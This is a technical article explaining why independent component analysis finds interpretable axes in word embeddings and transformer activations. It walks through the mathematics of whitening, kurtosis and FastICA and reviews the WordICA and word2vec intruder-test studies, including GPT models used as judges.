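# Independent component analysis of word embeddings and transformer activations

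## Why ICA can find axes that PCA cannot

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating measurements into the hidden signals that add up to them. In the usual cocktail-party example, two people talk at once, two microphones in different spots each pick up a different blend of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone. Neural-network researchers introduced the technique in the early 1980s, and much better algorithms followed in the mid-1990s (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, *Independent Component Analysis*, 2001). Early users cleaned up brain recordings with it and looked for hidden factors in financial data.

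Researchers have since applied ICA to the vectors that represent words in computer models. It often yields coordinates that people can name, such as one that is large for words about food and another that is large for words about cars. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and more familiar method, ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Its coordinates for the same vectors are usually much harder to name. Elementary mathematics explains most of this difference, and much of the explanation is already visible in two dimensions.

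### Vectors with unreadable coordinates

An embedding is a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, that a model assigns to a word, a token (a word or a piece of one), a sentence or an image. A static embedding is the same in every context, so "bank" has one vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, starts with a static embedding for each token and then revises it. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds its output to. An activation is the vector at one position inside one layer, and unlike a static embedding, it depends on the surrounding text.

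A single coordinate of such a vector usually doesn't measure anything in particular. People compare word vectors mainly by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these angles. Training therefore does little to favor one orientation over another, and *Word Embeddings* (2020) treats the orientation as random on every run. Training can leave more than the orientation undetermined, since *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points to linear maps that change the cosines without changing the training objective.

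Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) make a similar argument about transformers in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through general linear maps. If the stream is rotated and the opposite rotation is built into the weights, the network computes the same function with different coordinates. (One normalization step depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, but they could replace it without hurting performance.) A feature of the text should therefore spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each, which is under 4% when d = 768.

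Trained transformers are an exception to this rule in one respect, because a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer, out of 1,280. They suspected the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. The effect was large in small models trained with Adam but nearly absent in identical models trained with plain gradient descent and momentum. The outliers therefore look like a by-product of training and give no reason to expect that the other coordinates have a meaning, so anyone who wants readable axes has to find them in the data.

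### The mixing model

ICA models an observed vector x as x = As, where s is a list of hidden sources and A is the mixing matrix, whose columns are the directions in which each source contributes to x. In the cocktail party example, x holds the two microphone readings at one instant and s holds the two voices. For word embeddings, x is the vector of one word, and a source might be how much the word has to do with food. Only x is known, and ICA estimates both A and s by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

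The independence assumption is not strictly true of language, where food and restaurants, for example, tend to appear together. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) note in *Independent Component Analysis*, the usual reference tutorial for the method, that independence need not hold exactly in practice.

ICA can find axes that PCA cannot because independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, a pair of numbers takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The two numbers are uncorrelated but dependent, since whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees makes them the corners of a square. Each coordinate is then either 0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the coordinates are independent. But the variance of each coordinate is one half and the correlation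 is zero both before and after the rotation. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Whitening leaves the rotation open

In practice ICA runs in two steps. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, write them for a table X with one row per word and one column per coordinate, after subtracting the mean of each column:

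- Whiten: Z = XA. (This A is a whitening matrix, and has nothing to do with the mixing matrix above.)
- Rotate: S = ZR, where R is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation with perhaps a reflection.

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance one. A standard way to whiten data is to run PCA and divide each component by its standard deviation. If Z is the whitened data matrix, with n rows, then ZᵀZ/n is the identity matrix.

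The variance of the whitened data Z along any unit vector u is uᵀ(ZᵀZ/n)u = uᵀu = 1, so variance cannot distinguish between directions. For the same reason, any rotation of Z is also white. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja title their discussion of this "Whitening is only half ICA". A general d × d matrix has d² entries, and a rotation still has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or about half as many. For 300-dimensional word vectors, variances and correlations leave 44,850 angles undetermined.

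On unwhitened data, PCA picks definite directions, but they are always at right angles to one another in the original space, and their order reflects only variance. If the sources lie along directions that are not at right angles, no set of principal components can match them all. Whitening removes this obstacle by turning the unknown mixing matrix into a rotation, so only that rotation remains to be found.

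*WordICA* (Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen, 2010) shows one cloud of points in three orientations. The variance along the horizontal axis is 0.086, 0.087 and 0.089, with the small differences due to sampling noise. The kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, falls from 2.384 to 2.227 to 1.873. Unlike the variance, the kurtosis depends on the rotation, so it can guide a search for one.

The rotation preserves every inner product between the whitened vectors, so any task that relies on cosine similarity gives the same scores on S as on Z, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note. The rotation can change only how easy the individual coordinates are to interpret.

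### How a search for heavy tails undoes mixing

Two statistics describe the shape of a coordinate y's distribution once y has mean zero and variance one. Skewness is E(y³), the average cube, and measures how lopsided the distribution is. Excess kurtosis is E(y⁴) − 3, the average fourth power minus its value for a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Both are zero for a normal distribution. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has an excess kurtosis of 3.

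By the central limit theorem, sums of independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so a mixture of sources is usually closer to normal than the sources are. To undo the mixing, ICA looks for the directions with the greatest non-Gaussianity, meaning those along which the distribution of the data is furthest from normal.

For example, suppose a source is on for 1% of words and off for the rest, roughly as a topic like cookery might be. Scaled to mean zero and variance one, it equals 9.95 when on and −0.10 when off. The fourth power of 9.95 is about 9,800, and 1% of that is 98. Subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of about 95.

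A mix of several independent sources of this kind, y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, again has variance one if the squares of the weights add up to one. Hyvärinen and Oja use the rules that the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and that multiplying a variable by w multiplies its kurtosis by w⁴. Kurtosis here means the fourth-order cumulant, which is zero for a normal distribution and equals the excess kurtosis when the variance is one. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is therefore the sum of wᵢ⁴ times the excess kurtosis of each source. In an equal mix of two sources, each weight is 1/√2 and its fourth power is 1/4, which gives (1/4 + 1/4) × 95 = 47.5. With one hundred sources, each weight is 1/10 and the excess kurtosis is 0.95.

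| Sources in an equal mix | Excess kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Because the squared weights add up to one, the sum of their fourth powers is at most one, and it equals one only when a single weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Only the unmixed sources therefore reach the highest possible kurtosis, 95. When the sources differ in kurtosis, each is still a local maximum, but the maxima have different heights. Skewness declines more slowly with mixing, but it can cancel out. The difference of two equally skewed sources, (s₁ − s₂)/√2, has zero skewness but still has a kurtosis of 47.5.

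The same formula estimates the excess kurtosis of the unreadable coordinates. If 300 such sources fill a whitened 300-dimensional space, a randomly chosen direction has an expected excess kurtosis of about 0.94, a hundredth of a source's. Values along that direction look almost normally distributed, and its top words would be a jumble.

Whether real vectors contain sources like these is an empirical question. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) offer the intuition that interpretable directions in language models tend to respond to few tokens, and so should look less Gaussian than random directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured heavy tails along the axes that ICA found in static word embeddings.

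Besides the central limit theorem argument, there is a formal link between non-Gaussianity and independence. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal one has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Negentropy is the amount by which a coordinate's entropy falls short of that maximum. Hyvärinen and Oja show that for uncorrelated coordinates of variance one, the mutual information between them equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Mutual information is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent, so the rotation that makes them most non-Gaussian, measured by total negentropy, also makes them as independent as a rotation can.

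### FastICA, step by step

Negentropy is hard to compute from data. Kurtosis is easy to compute, but a handful of extreme points can dominate it. If one word in 10,000 sits far from all the rest along some direction, perhaps because of a misprint in the corpus, the excess kurtosis along that direction is nearly 10,000. This is over a hundred times that of the cookery topic, so a search for high kurtosis would pick the misprint's direction over the topic's.

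FastICA, the standard algorithm and the one used in most ICA studies of language, usually replaces the fourth power with the function G(y) = log cosh y. This function behaves like y²/2 near zero but grows only like |y| for large values, so a value of 10 contributes about 9.3 instead of 10,000. The measure of non-Gaussianity is the squared difference between the average of G over the data and its average for a normal variable, which is about 0.375. This measure is 0.077 for the 1% source and 0.057 for an equal mix of two, so the pure source still scores higher. The lone misprint scores 0.133. Log-cosh therefore reduces the advantage of outliers from a factor of a hundred to less than two, but does not eliminate it.

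To find one component in the whitened data, FastICA proceeds as follows.

1. Start with a random direction w of length one.
2. Compute the score y = wᵀz of every data point z.
3. Form a new vector: the average of z·tanh(y), minus w times the average of 1 − tanh²(y). (The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh, and 1 − tanh² is the derivative of tanh.)
4. Rescale the new vector to length one.
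5. If it points the same way as the old w, or exactly the opposite way, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 is an approximate form of Newton's method for finding an optimum, and it needs no step size. Its effect is easiest to see in the version based on kurtosis, which uses y³ in place of tanh(y). If we express w as the weights it gives to the hidden sources, one update cubes each weight and multiplies it by the kurtosis of its source. For two sources with equal kurtosis and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.42, then to 0.075, then to 0.0004, so three updates almost remove the weaker source. Hyvärinen and Oja describe the convergence as cubic, or at least quadratic, provided that the data follow the ICA model. Activations often don't follow it, and Liu and Han found that unmodified FastICA can be slow or fail to converge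 on many transformer layers.

Separate runs of the algorithm could all end at the same source, so finding many components requires keeping their directions perpendicular. This works because independent components are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated directions are perpendicular in whitened space. The algorithm can find components one at a time and, after each update, subtract the parts of the current direction that point along earlier ones. Or it can update all directions together and then make them perpendicular with W ← (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, where the rows of W are the directions. The joint method treats all components the same way, so it avoids the one-at-a-time method's problem of errors in early components carrying over to later ones.

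### What ICA leaves undetermined

The equation x = As fixes the sources only up to sign, scale and order. For example, x stays the same if a source and its column in A are both flipped, or if one is doubled and the other halved. By convention, users give every component a variance of one. Yamagiwa and colleagues then flip each axis so that its skewness is positive and sort the axes from most to least skewed, so "Axis 1" is first only because of this ranking. Since every component has the same variance, its variance can't be used to judge its importance in the original vectors, and whitening magnifies directions that hardly varied. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding the smallest principal components beforehand, which often reduces noise.

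Gaussian sources are a harder limit. Two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no statistic of any order can reveal how it was rotated. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when only some of the sources are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the others but returns arbitrary blends of the Gaussian ones. A single Gaussian source causes no trouble because there is no other Gaussian source to blend it with. The software doesn't flag these blends. If a user requests 300 components, it returns 300, and those closest to Gaussian may be no more meaningful than random directions.

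ICA returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find even when the data contain no independent sources, so a successful run does not prove that such sources exist. Statisticians knew this search for non-Gaussian directions earlier as projection pursuit. Finding out whether the directions mean anything requires separate tests with human judges or practical tasks.

The last restriction is that ICA in its basic form finds at most d components in a d-dimensional space, because a rotation of that space has only d axes. The limit is 300 for a typical set of word vectors and 768 for a small transformer, and language surely has more distinguishable topics and patterns than that.

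The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the main alternative to ICA for language models, does not have this limit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, based theirs on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, provided that few are active at once. An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's value by a vector, called the feature's decoder direction, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature values and pushes most of them to zero. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, which can contain far more directions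 than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes it, drops the penalty and keeps exactly the k largest features for each token, while the JumpReLU design in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) sets every value below a threshold to zero. ICA has no such cutoff, and each of its components is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, with a positive or negative value for every token.

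## Word features from co-occurrence counts: WordICA

Before neural networks were used to produce word vectors, researchers built them from word counts. The best-known method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), counts how often each word occurs in each document, then compresses the resulting table with singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorization closely related to PCA. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, which is enough for tasks such as picking synonyms, but the individual coordinates are as hard to interpret as principal components.

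Timo Honkela, Aapo Hyvärinen and Jaakko Väyrynen tried to fix this by adding ICA's rotation. They published their first results in 2004 and a full account of the method, WordICA, in 2010. They asked whether categories like those linguists assign by hand would emerge from untagged text, such as a feature shared by "must", "can" and "may". The Brown corpus, a standard collection of tagged English text, has 82 such hand-assigned categories, which cover parts of speech, inflections, punctuation marks and the like.

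### From counts to features

WordICA needs a list of words to analyze and a list of context words, which are the most frequent words in the corpus. Each column of the matrix X stands for an analyzed word, and each row stands for a context, meaning a context word in a particular position, such as "be" immediately to the right of the analyzed word. Each entry counts how often the analyzed word occurs in that context. The column for "must" would have a large number in the row for a following "be" and zeros in most other rows.

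Three steps turn the counts into features:

1. Replace each count with log(count + 1). This keeps very frequent words from dominating. A count of 10,000 is a thousand times as large as a count of 10, but after this step it is only 3.8 times as large. Zeros stay zero.
2. Subtract the mean of each row and factor the matrix as X = UDVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and of length one, and D is diagonal. Keep only the largest entries of D and the matching columns of V, one for each feature wanted. Each row of V then holds the SVD features of one word. These features are uncorrelated, and rescaling them to variance one completes the whitening.
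3. Rotate the whitened features with FastICA.

The rotation is the only difference between the SVD features and the ICA features, which makes for a clean comparison.

A rotation can only help if the data are non-Gaussian. Honkela and colleagues argue that word counts are non-Gaussian because they are sparse. Each word occurs in few of the possible contexts, so most entries are zero or small and a few are large. They also note that the brain seems to encode images and sounds sparsely and suggest that it may treat language similarly, though they don't claim that the brain "does ICA". Sparse counts suggest that the SVD features are non-Gaussian but don't establish it, because each feature is a weighted sum of up to 2,000 log counts, and such sums can be close to normally distributed even when the counts aren't.

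### Ten features for a hundred words

The first experiment was small enough to check by hand. The text was 4.9 million words of e-mail from Connectionists, a mailing list for neural network researchers. Honkela and colleagues chose 100 common words and counted which of the 2,000 most frequent words came immediately after each of them. They then extracted ten features. (For this run they transposed the matrix, which changes what ICA assumes to be independent, but they found no significant difference in the results.)

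| Feature | Strongest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | or, and, is, are, have |
| 2 | is, are, have, has, I |
| 3 | paper, information, it, papers, system |
| 4 | science, university, engineering, research, psychology |
| 5 | networks, systems, learning, models, processing |
| 6 | a, the, and, or, their |
| 7 | the, an, and, or, their |
| 8 | neural, computational, cognitive, network, adaptive |
| 9 | their, our, your, my, learning |
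| 10 | will, can, may, should, would |

Feature 10 groups modal verbs, as hoped, and feature 8 consists mostly of adjectives. Some words combine features sensibly. "Model", "network" and "problem" are strong on feature 3, while their plurals are strong on both 3 and 5. "Psychology", "neuroscience" and "science" combine feature 3 with feature 4, which seems to represent academic fields. Sorting each word into a single cluster could not represent such overlaps.

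Other features are less clear. Features 6 and 7 contain nearly the same words, and feature 1 mixes conjunctions with verbs. The modal verbs share no feature with other verbs, which Honkela and colleagues found slightly disappointing. "Network" appears among the adjectives because list members often used it before another noun, as in "neural network society". Such a noun is hard to tell from an adjective when the only context is the following word. Honkela and colleagues attribute some of the mixing to the limit of ten features, and say it is an open question how to choose the best number.

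This experiment is a demonstration more than a test. The researchers chose words from familiar grammatical classes, left out particles and similar words because many of them behave unlike any other word, and themselves judged the features. They also didn't publish the corresponding lists for SVD.

### Scoring features against grammatical categories

In the second experiment, Honkela and colleagues used a score instead of their own judgment. The text was 22 million words of e-books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They analyzed the 10,000 most frequent words that also occur in the Brown corpus. They used the 1,000 most frequent words as contexts, counted separately before and after the analyzed word, which again makes 2,000 contexts. They took 58 word categories from the Brown corpus and assigned each word to every category with which it is tagged at least once, so "clean" can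 be both an adjective and a verb.

To compare the features with these categories, they used a separation measure from Väyrynen and Honkela (2005), *Comparison of Independent Component Analysis and Singular Value Decomposition*. It takes two categories, such as adjectives and verbs, and two features, and plots every word at the point (x, y) given by its values on the two features. Ideally, adjectives lie far out along the x-axis, verbs lie far out along the y-axis, words that are both lie far from the origin in any direction, and all other words lie at the origin. The score is an average over all words. A word that is only an adjective contributes |x| − |y|, and a word that is only a verb contributes |y| − |x|. A word in both categories contributes its distance from the origin, and a word in neither contributes minus that distance.

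Here is an invented example with four words, before and after a rotation by 45 degrees:

| Word | Category | Position | Adds | Rotated position | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | adjective | (3, 0) | 3 | (2.1, 2.1) | 0 |
| eat | verb | (0, 3) | 3 | (−2.1, 2.1) | 0 |
| clean | both | (2, 2) | 2.8 | (0, 2.8) | 2.8 |
| of | neither | (0, 1) | −1 | (−0.7, 0.7) | −1 |

The average falls from 1.96 to 0.46, although the distances between the words stay the same. "Happy" and "eat" are still easy to tell apart, but doing so now requires both features.

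For each pair of categories, the measure keeps the score of the best pair of features. The final score is the average over all 1,711 pairs of categories, including each category paired with itself. Honkela and colleagues plotted this score for 20 to 80 features, running ICA five times at each size because it starts from a random point. The scores all lie between −1.7 and −1.1. They are negative because most words belong to neither category in a typical pair, and the measure subtracts the distance of each of these words from the origin. ICA scores clearly higher than SVD at every size. With 60 features, adjectives and verbs line up with the axes much better on the best ICA pair than on the best SVD pair. Some of the words that seem out of place in the ICA plot are adverbs, or adjectives that the Brown tags had missed.

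Both methods score higher with more features. For SVD, however, the score can't drop when features are added, because its first 80 features include its first 20, so the best pair from the smaller set is still available.

The measure also favors sparse features in general, which makes ICA's lead harder to interpret. All features have variance one, but a heavy-tailed feature has more of its values near zero. The average absolute value is 0.80 for a normal distribution, 0.71 for a Laplace distribution and only 0.20 for a source that is on for 1% of words. Words in neither category therefore subtract less from the score when the features are heavy-tailed, even if those features have nothing to do with grammar. Scoring the same features against randomly shuffled tags would show how much of the lead comes from this effect. The adjective and verb plots are better evidence of a real match, though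 they cover only one pair of categories.

Honkela and colleagues had good reason to test features one or two at a time. A rotation loses no information, so a linear classifier that uses all the features can draw the same boundaries with ICA features as with SVD features.

### Short and long contexts

The features also depend on what counts as a context. LSA uses whole documents and finds topics, whereas WordICA uses adjacent words and finds mostly grammar. Honkela and colleagues explain that treating a long context as an unordered bag of words hides practically all grammatical information. Knowing that "be" often comes right after "must" reveals far more about "must" than knowing that both words occur in the same document.

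Linguists draw a related distinction between paradigmatic relations, where words can replace each other, like "apple" and "pear", and syntagmatic relations, where words occur together, like "apple" and "eat". *Unsupervised methods in multilingual and multimodal semantic modeling*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, applied ICA to two collections of Farsi text. Counting words by document gave only syntagmatic clusters, while counting them by neighboring words gave both kinds. Väyrynen's dissertation, *Emergence of representations in natural data* (2017), also concludes that choices like this have a very large effect on the features.

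ICA can also find features of meaning from short contexts. Lindh-Knuutila and Honkela (2015), in *Exploratory analysis of semantic categories*, used one word on either side, with counts from Wikipedia. One of their test sets contains only nouns, which holds grammar mostly constant. Its 528 words come from 53 categories of ten words each, such as sports, metals and kitchen utensils. They counted a category as found if at least six of the ten strongest words on some component belonged to it, or at least nine under a stricter rule. With 50 components, ICA found 37 of the 53 categories by the looser rule and 17 by the stricter one, on average over ten runs. When they assigned words to categories at random, they never found a category.

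Sports, sciences and male first names emerged easily, while furniture and carpenter's tools rarely did. Going from 80 to 100 components lowered the strict count from 17 to 15, probably because some categories split across several components. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that describes each word as a mix of topics, did much worse than ICA at 20 components but slightly better at 80. ICA therefore has no general advantage over other methods for finding interpretable features. The task was also easier than with ordinary text, since ICA was run only on words from the test categories, with equal numbers from each.

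### Keeping only the largest features

If individual ICA features are meaningful, a few of them should be enough to describe a word. Väyrynen, Honkela and Lasse Lindqvist tested this in a paper for the workshop volume *Semantic Content Acquisition and Representation (SCAR) 2007*, edited by Sahlgren and Knutsson (2007). They made vectors for the 50,000 most common words in each corpus, using a window of 21 words. For each word, they kept a fixed number of features, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. In their example, "election" and "candidate" each keep ten features but share only two, so the similarity between the resulting vectors depends only on those two.

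They used these similarities to answer multiple-choice vocabulary questions, most of which they generated automatically. In one question, the task is to pick the word that goes with "corrupt" from 16 options, including "crook", "plaice" and "toolbox". ICA and SVD performed the same when all the features were kept, as expected for a rotation. When some were removed, the shortened ICA vectors beat even the full SVD vectors on 16,638 questions from a thesaurus and 4,582 from people's word associations, while shortening the SVD vectors did not help. These vectors had 80 features and came from Project Gutenberg books.

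Results were mixed for vectors built from the proceedings of the European Parliament. In Swedish, ICA vectors kept their precision when more than half of the features were removed. In English, the advantage of ICA was less clear. In Finnish, shortened ICA and SVD vectors performed about equally well, and Väyrynen, Honkela and Lindqvist could not explain why.

ICA also had no clear advantage on the one test with questions written by people, the synonym section of TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. The section has only 80 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be chance. Its wrong options are also closer in meaning to the right one than those in the generated questions, which are random words that a rough idea of the topic is often enough to rule out. The experiments therefore support the claim that a few ICA features preserve a word's general area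 of meaning, but not that they preserve finer distinctions.

### Two languages in one space

Väyrynen and Lindh-Knuutila (2006), in *Emergence of multilingual representations by independent component analysis using parallel corpora*, applied ICA to pairs of translated sentences and obtained a shared set of features for words in different languages. Honkela and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They report that related words in different languages lie close together in the space of components, and thought this might help find translations of words and phrases. Because the sentence pairs already link the languages, the result doesn't show that ICA would find the same features in each language on its own. Later studies tested this by fitting each language separately.

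## Word2vec components and the word intruder test

WordICA starts from word counts. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, instead trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near a given word, and uses the weights learned for each word as its vector. Tomáš Musil and David Mareček, of Charles University in Prague, tested whether ICA finds readable axes in these vectors too. They reported preliminary results in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features* (2022). The published version, *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (2024), adds language models as judges.

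The 512-dimensional vectors were trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a corpus of mostly news articles, and FastICA split them into 512 components, the maximum possible. The context of a word extended up to ten words away, compared with single neighbors in most of the WordICA experiments, and the components mostly reflect meaning and topic instead of grammar.

### Why most components have one meaningful end

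Musil and Mareček describe each end of a component with two lists. The extreme-words have the most extreme values at that end. The strong-words have a larger absolute value on this component than on any other. The lists can be quite different. On a component for people, the extreme-words begin with "motorcyclist", "cyclist" and "hiker", and the strong-words begin with "man", "woman" and "journalist".

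A hired annotator read both kinds of list for each end of all 512 components. Only one end had a recognizable meaning in 378 components, both ends did in 15, and neither did in 119.

This lopsidedness makes sense if components represent features that few words have. Tennis words can cluster at one end of a component, but no words mean the opposite of tennis, so the other end has no comparable group. Words unrelated to tennis all lie near zero, and which of them come last depends on small chance effects in training. A few components contrast two groups. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, one component has "feminist", "headmistress" and "abbess" at one end and male first names such as "Harold" and "Robert" at the other.

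Musil and Mareček counted one-sided components without an annotator by classing a component as one-sided if at least 70% of its strong-words are on the same side, positive or negative. They report 361 one-sided components and 161 spread-out ones. These add up to 522, but there are only 512 components, so at least one count is wrong, though the one-sided share is close to 70% either way. In a later paper on the Llama 3 language models, *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) call the components of word embeddings "almost always one-sided", which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

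The spread-out components have few strong words, scattered over both sides, and the annotator usually found no meaning in them. Musil and Mareček consider them noise. A second run of FastICA from a different random start supports this, because most of the interpretable components had a close match in it and most of the others did not. Nearly Gaussian directions should vary between runs. Later studies repeat the algorithm many times and cluster the results to filter out such components.

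The annotator's labels are not entirely independent evidence for one-sidedness. The meaningful end of a one-sided component was always the end with more strong-words, but the annotator could see the strong-words, and a theme is easier to spot in a longer list.

### How the intruder test works

The word intruder test reduces the risk of reading a theme into a random list of words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues invented it for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), after noticing that researchers usually assumed topics were meaningful. A judge sees a topic's five most probable words and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and must pick the odd one out. Most people find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, the judge can only guess.

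Musil and Mareček used five words per question:

1. Take the four most extreme words at one end of a component.
2. Choose another component at random, and pick the intruder at random from its top 10% of words.
3. Ask a judge which of the five words doesn't belong. A random guess is right 20% of the time.

The word intruder test covered both ends of all 512 components, for a total of 1,024 questions. Components with only one meaningful end therefore limit the score. If every component were like this and judges always found the intruder at the meaningful end, they would score about 60%, with 50 percentage points from those ends and about 10 from guessing at the others.

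Three people took the test independently. In the 2022 results, all three found the intruder in 211 of the 1,024 ICA questions, compared with about 8 expected by chance. One annotator scored 46%. If all three had scored 46% and their successes were unrelated, they would all have been right on only about 100 questions. The annotators therefore tended to succeed on the same questions, as one would expect if some component ends are coherent and others are not.

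For the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Musil and Mareček added a safeguard against position bias, a tendency to favor answers in certain positions whatever they contain. They asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in every position, and counted a success if the model found it at least three times. A model that always chose the second word would be right once in five and fail. A model that guessed afresh each time would pass only about 6% of the questions, which lowers the ceiling for one-sided components to about 53%. (If it instead stuck with the same randomly chosen word in every order, it would still pass 20%.)

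Rotating the position of the correct option matters less with newer models but is still useful with small ones. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions through all four positions. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

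### What the judges found

| Judge | ICA | Raw word2vec | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 42% | 31% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 467 (46%) | 292 (29%) | 274 (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 524 (51%) | 273 (27%) | – |

Each count is out of 1,024 questions. ICA scores highest with every judge. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it leads raw word2vec by 175 questions, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The difference between PCA and raw word2vec is small enough that it could be due to chance.

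The PCA result is the most informative comparison because it shows that the rise from 274 to 467 comes from ICA's rotation. Whitening rescales each principal component but doesn't change the order of the words along it, so the intruder questions would be the same for whitened data.

The results also correlate with the share of strong-words (r = 0.65), which fits the idea that a component's meaning is at the end where its strong-words are concentrated.

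Much of the gap between ICA's human score of 42% and the higher scores for other kinds of word vectors comes from testing the meaningless end of each ICA component as well as the meaningful one. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained an early sparse autoencoder that converts each word2vec vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Crowdworkers found the intruder for 75% of its dimensions, compared with 26% for raw word2vec, but the study tested only the top of each dimension and took the majority vote of three workers. If ICA's meaningless ends scored 20%, the rate expected from guessing, its meaningful ends must have averaged about 64% to give 42% overall. The studies also used different corpora and vocabularies, so they don't show which method gives more readable axes.

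GPT-3.5 and the human judges had similar total scores, but they may have succeeded on different components. Better evidence comes from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which adapted the test to features of sparse autoencoders, using short passages of text instead of single words. On 56 features, the scores of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Paulo and Belrose, who served as the human judges and usually scored higher than the model. A small Llama model found only 27% of the intruders, so the choice of judge matters. Another automatic version of the test uses distances between word vectors instead of a judge.

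The way Musil and Mareček chose intruders might sometimes produce a word that belongs to the tested component. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues required the intruder to have low probability in the tested topic. Musil and Mareček state no such condition. This should rarely matter for a narrow component, since a random word is unlikely to belong to it, but it could matter when two components are related, such as football and tennis.

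Word frequency is a more serious concern, because extreme-words are often rare names, and a common word among them could stand out even if the names have nothing in common. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, a study of topic models, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) prevented this by choosing intruders about as frequent as the topic's top words. Without such matching, frequency could help explain why even raw word2vec coordinates scored above 20%.

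Names can also make a coherent component look incoherent. One component in the news vectors begins with "David", "Copperfield", "Archuleta" and "Beckham". A judge who has never heard of the singer David Archuleta might well choose "Archuleta" as the intruder. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns because their early experiments required too much encyclopedic knowledge. News is full of names, so the human scores in particular may understate how many components are coherent.

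### From "only some" to "most"

In 2022 Musil and Mareček concluded that "only some" of the components represent semantic features, while the 2024 version says that most do. The evidence changed less than the wording, since in the 2022 version the annotator had already found a meaning for 393 of the 512 components (77%), and about 70% pass the test for one-sidedness.

The intruder scores also give a rough estimate of how many components have a clear meaning. If judges always find the intruder at a coherent end and guess everywhere else, the human score implies about 280 coherent ends, enough for 55% of the components at one end each. GPT-4's score implies about 400, or 78%, even if its guesses succeed 20% of the time. Frequency cues would make these estimates too high, while unfamiliar names would make them too low. It is fair to say that most components have a clear meaning, but between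 a fifth and almost half may not.

### Multiplying components

If components are features, we should be able to search for words that have two of them. Musil and Mareček first flip the sign of components where necessary so that their strong-words have positive values on average. They then multiply each word's values on the two components and list the words with the highest products.

Multiplying the values works roughly like a logical "and". A word with a value of 6 on both components gets 36, while a word with 15 on one and 0.5 on the other gets 7.5. Adding the values would rank the second word higher, with 15.5 against 12. Two negative values also give a positive product, but after the flip most negative values are close to zero.

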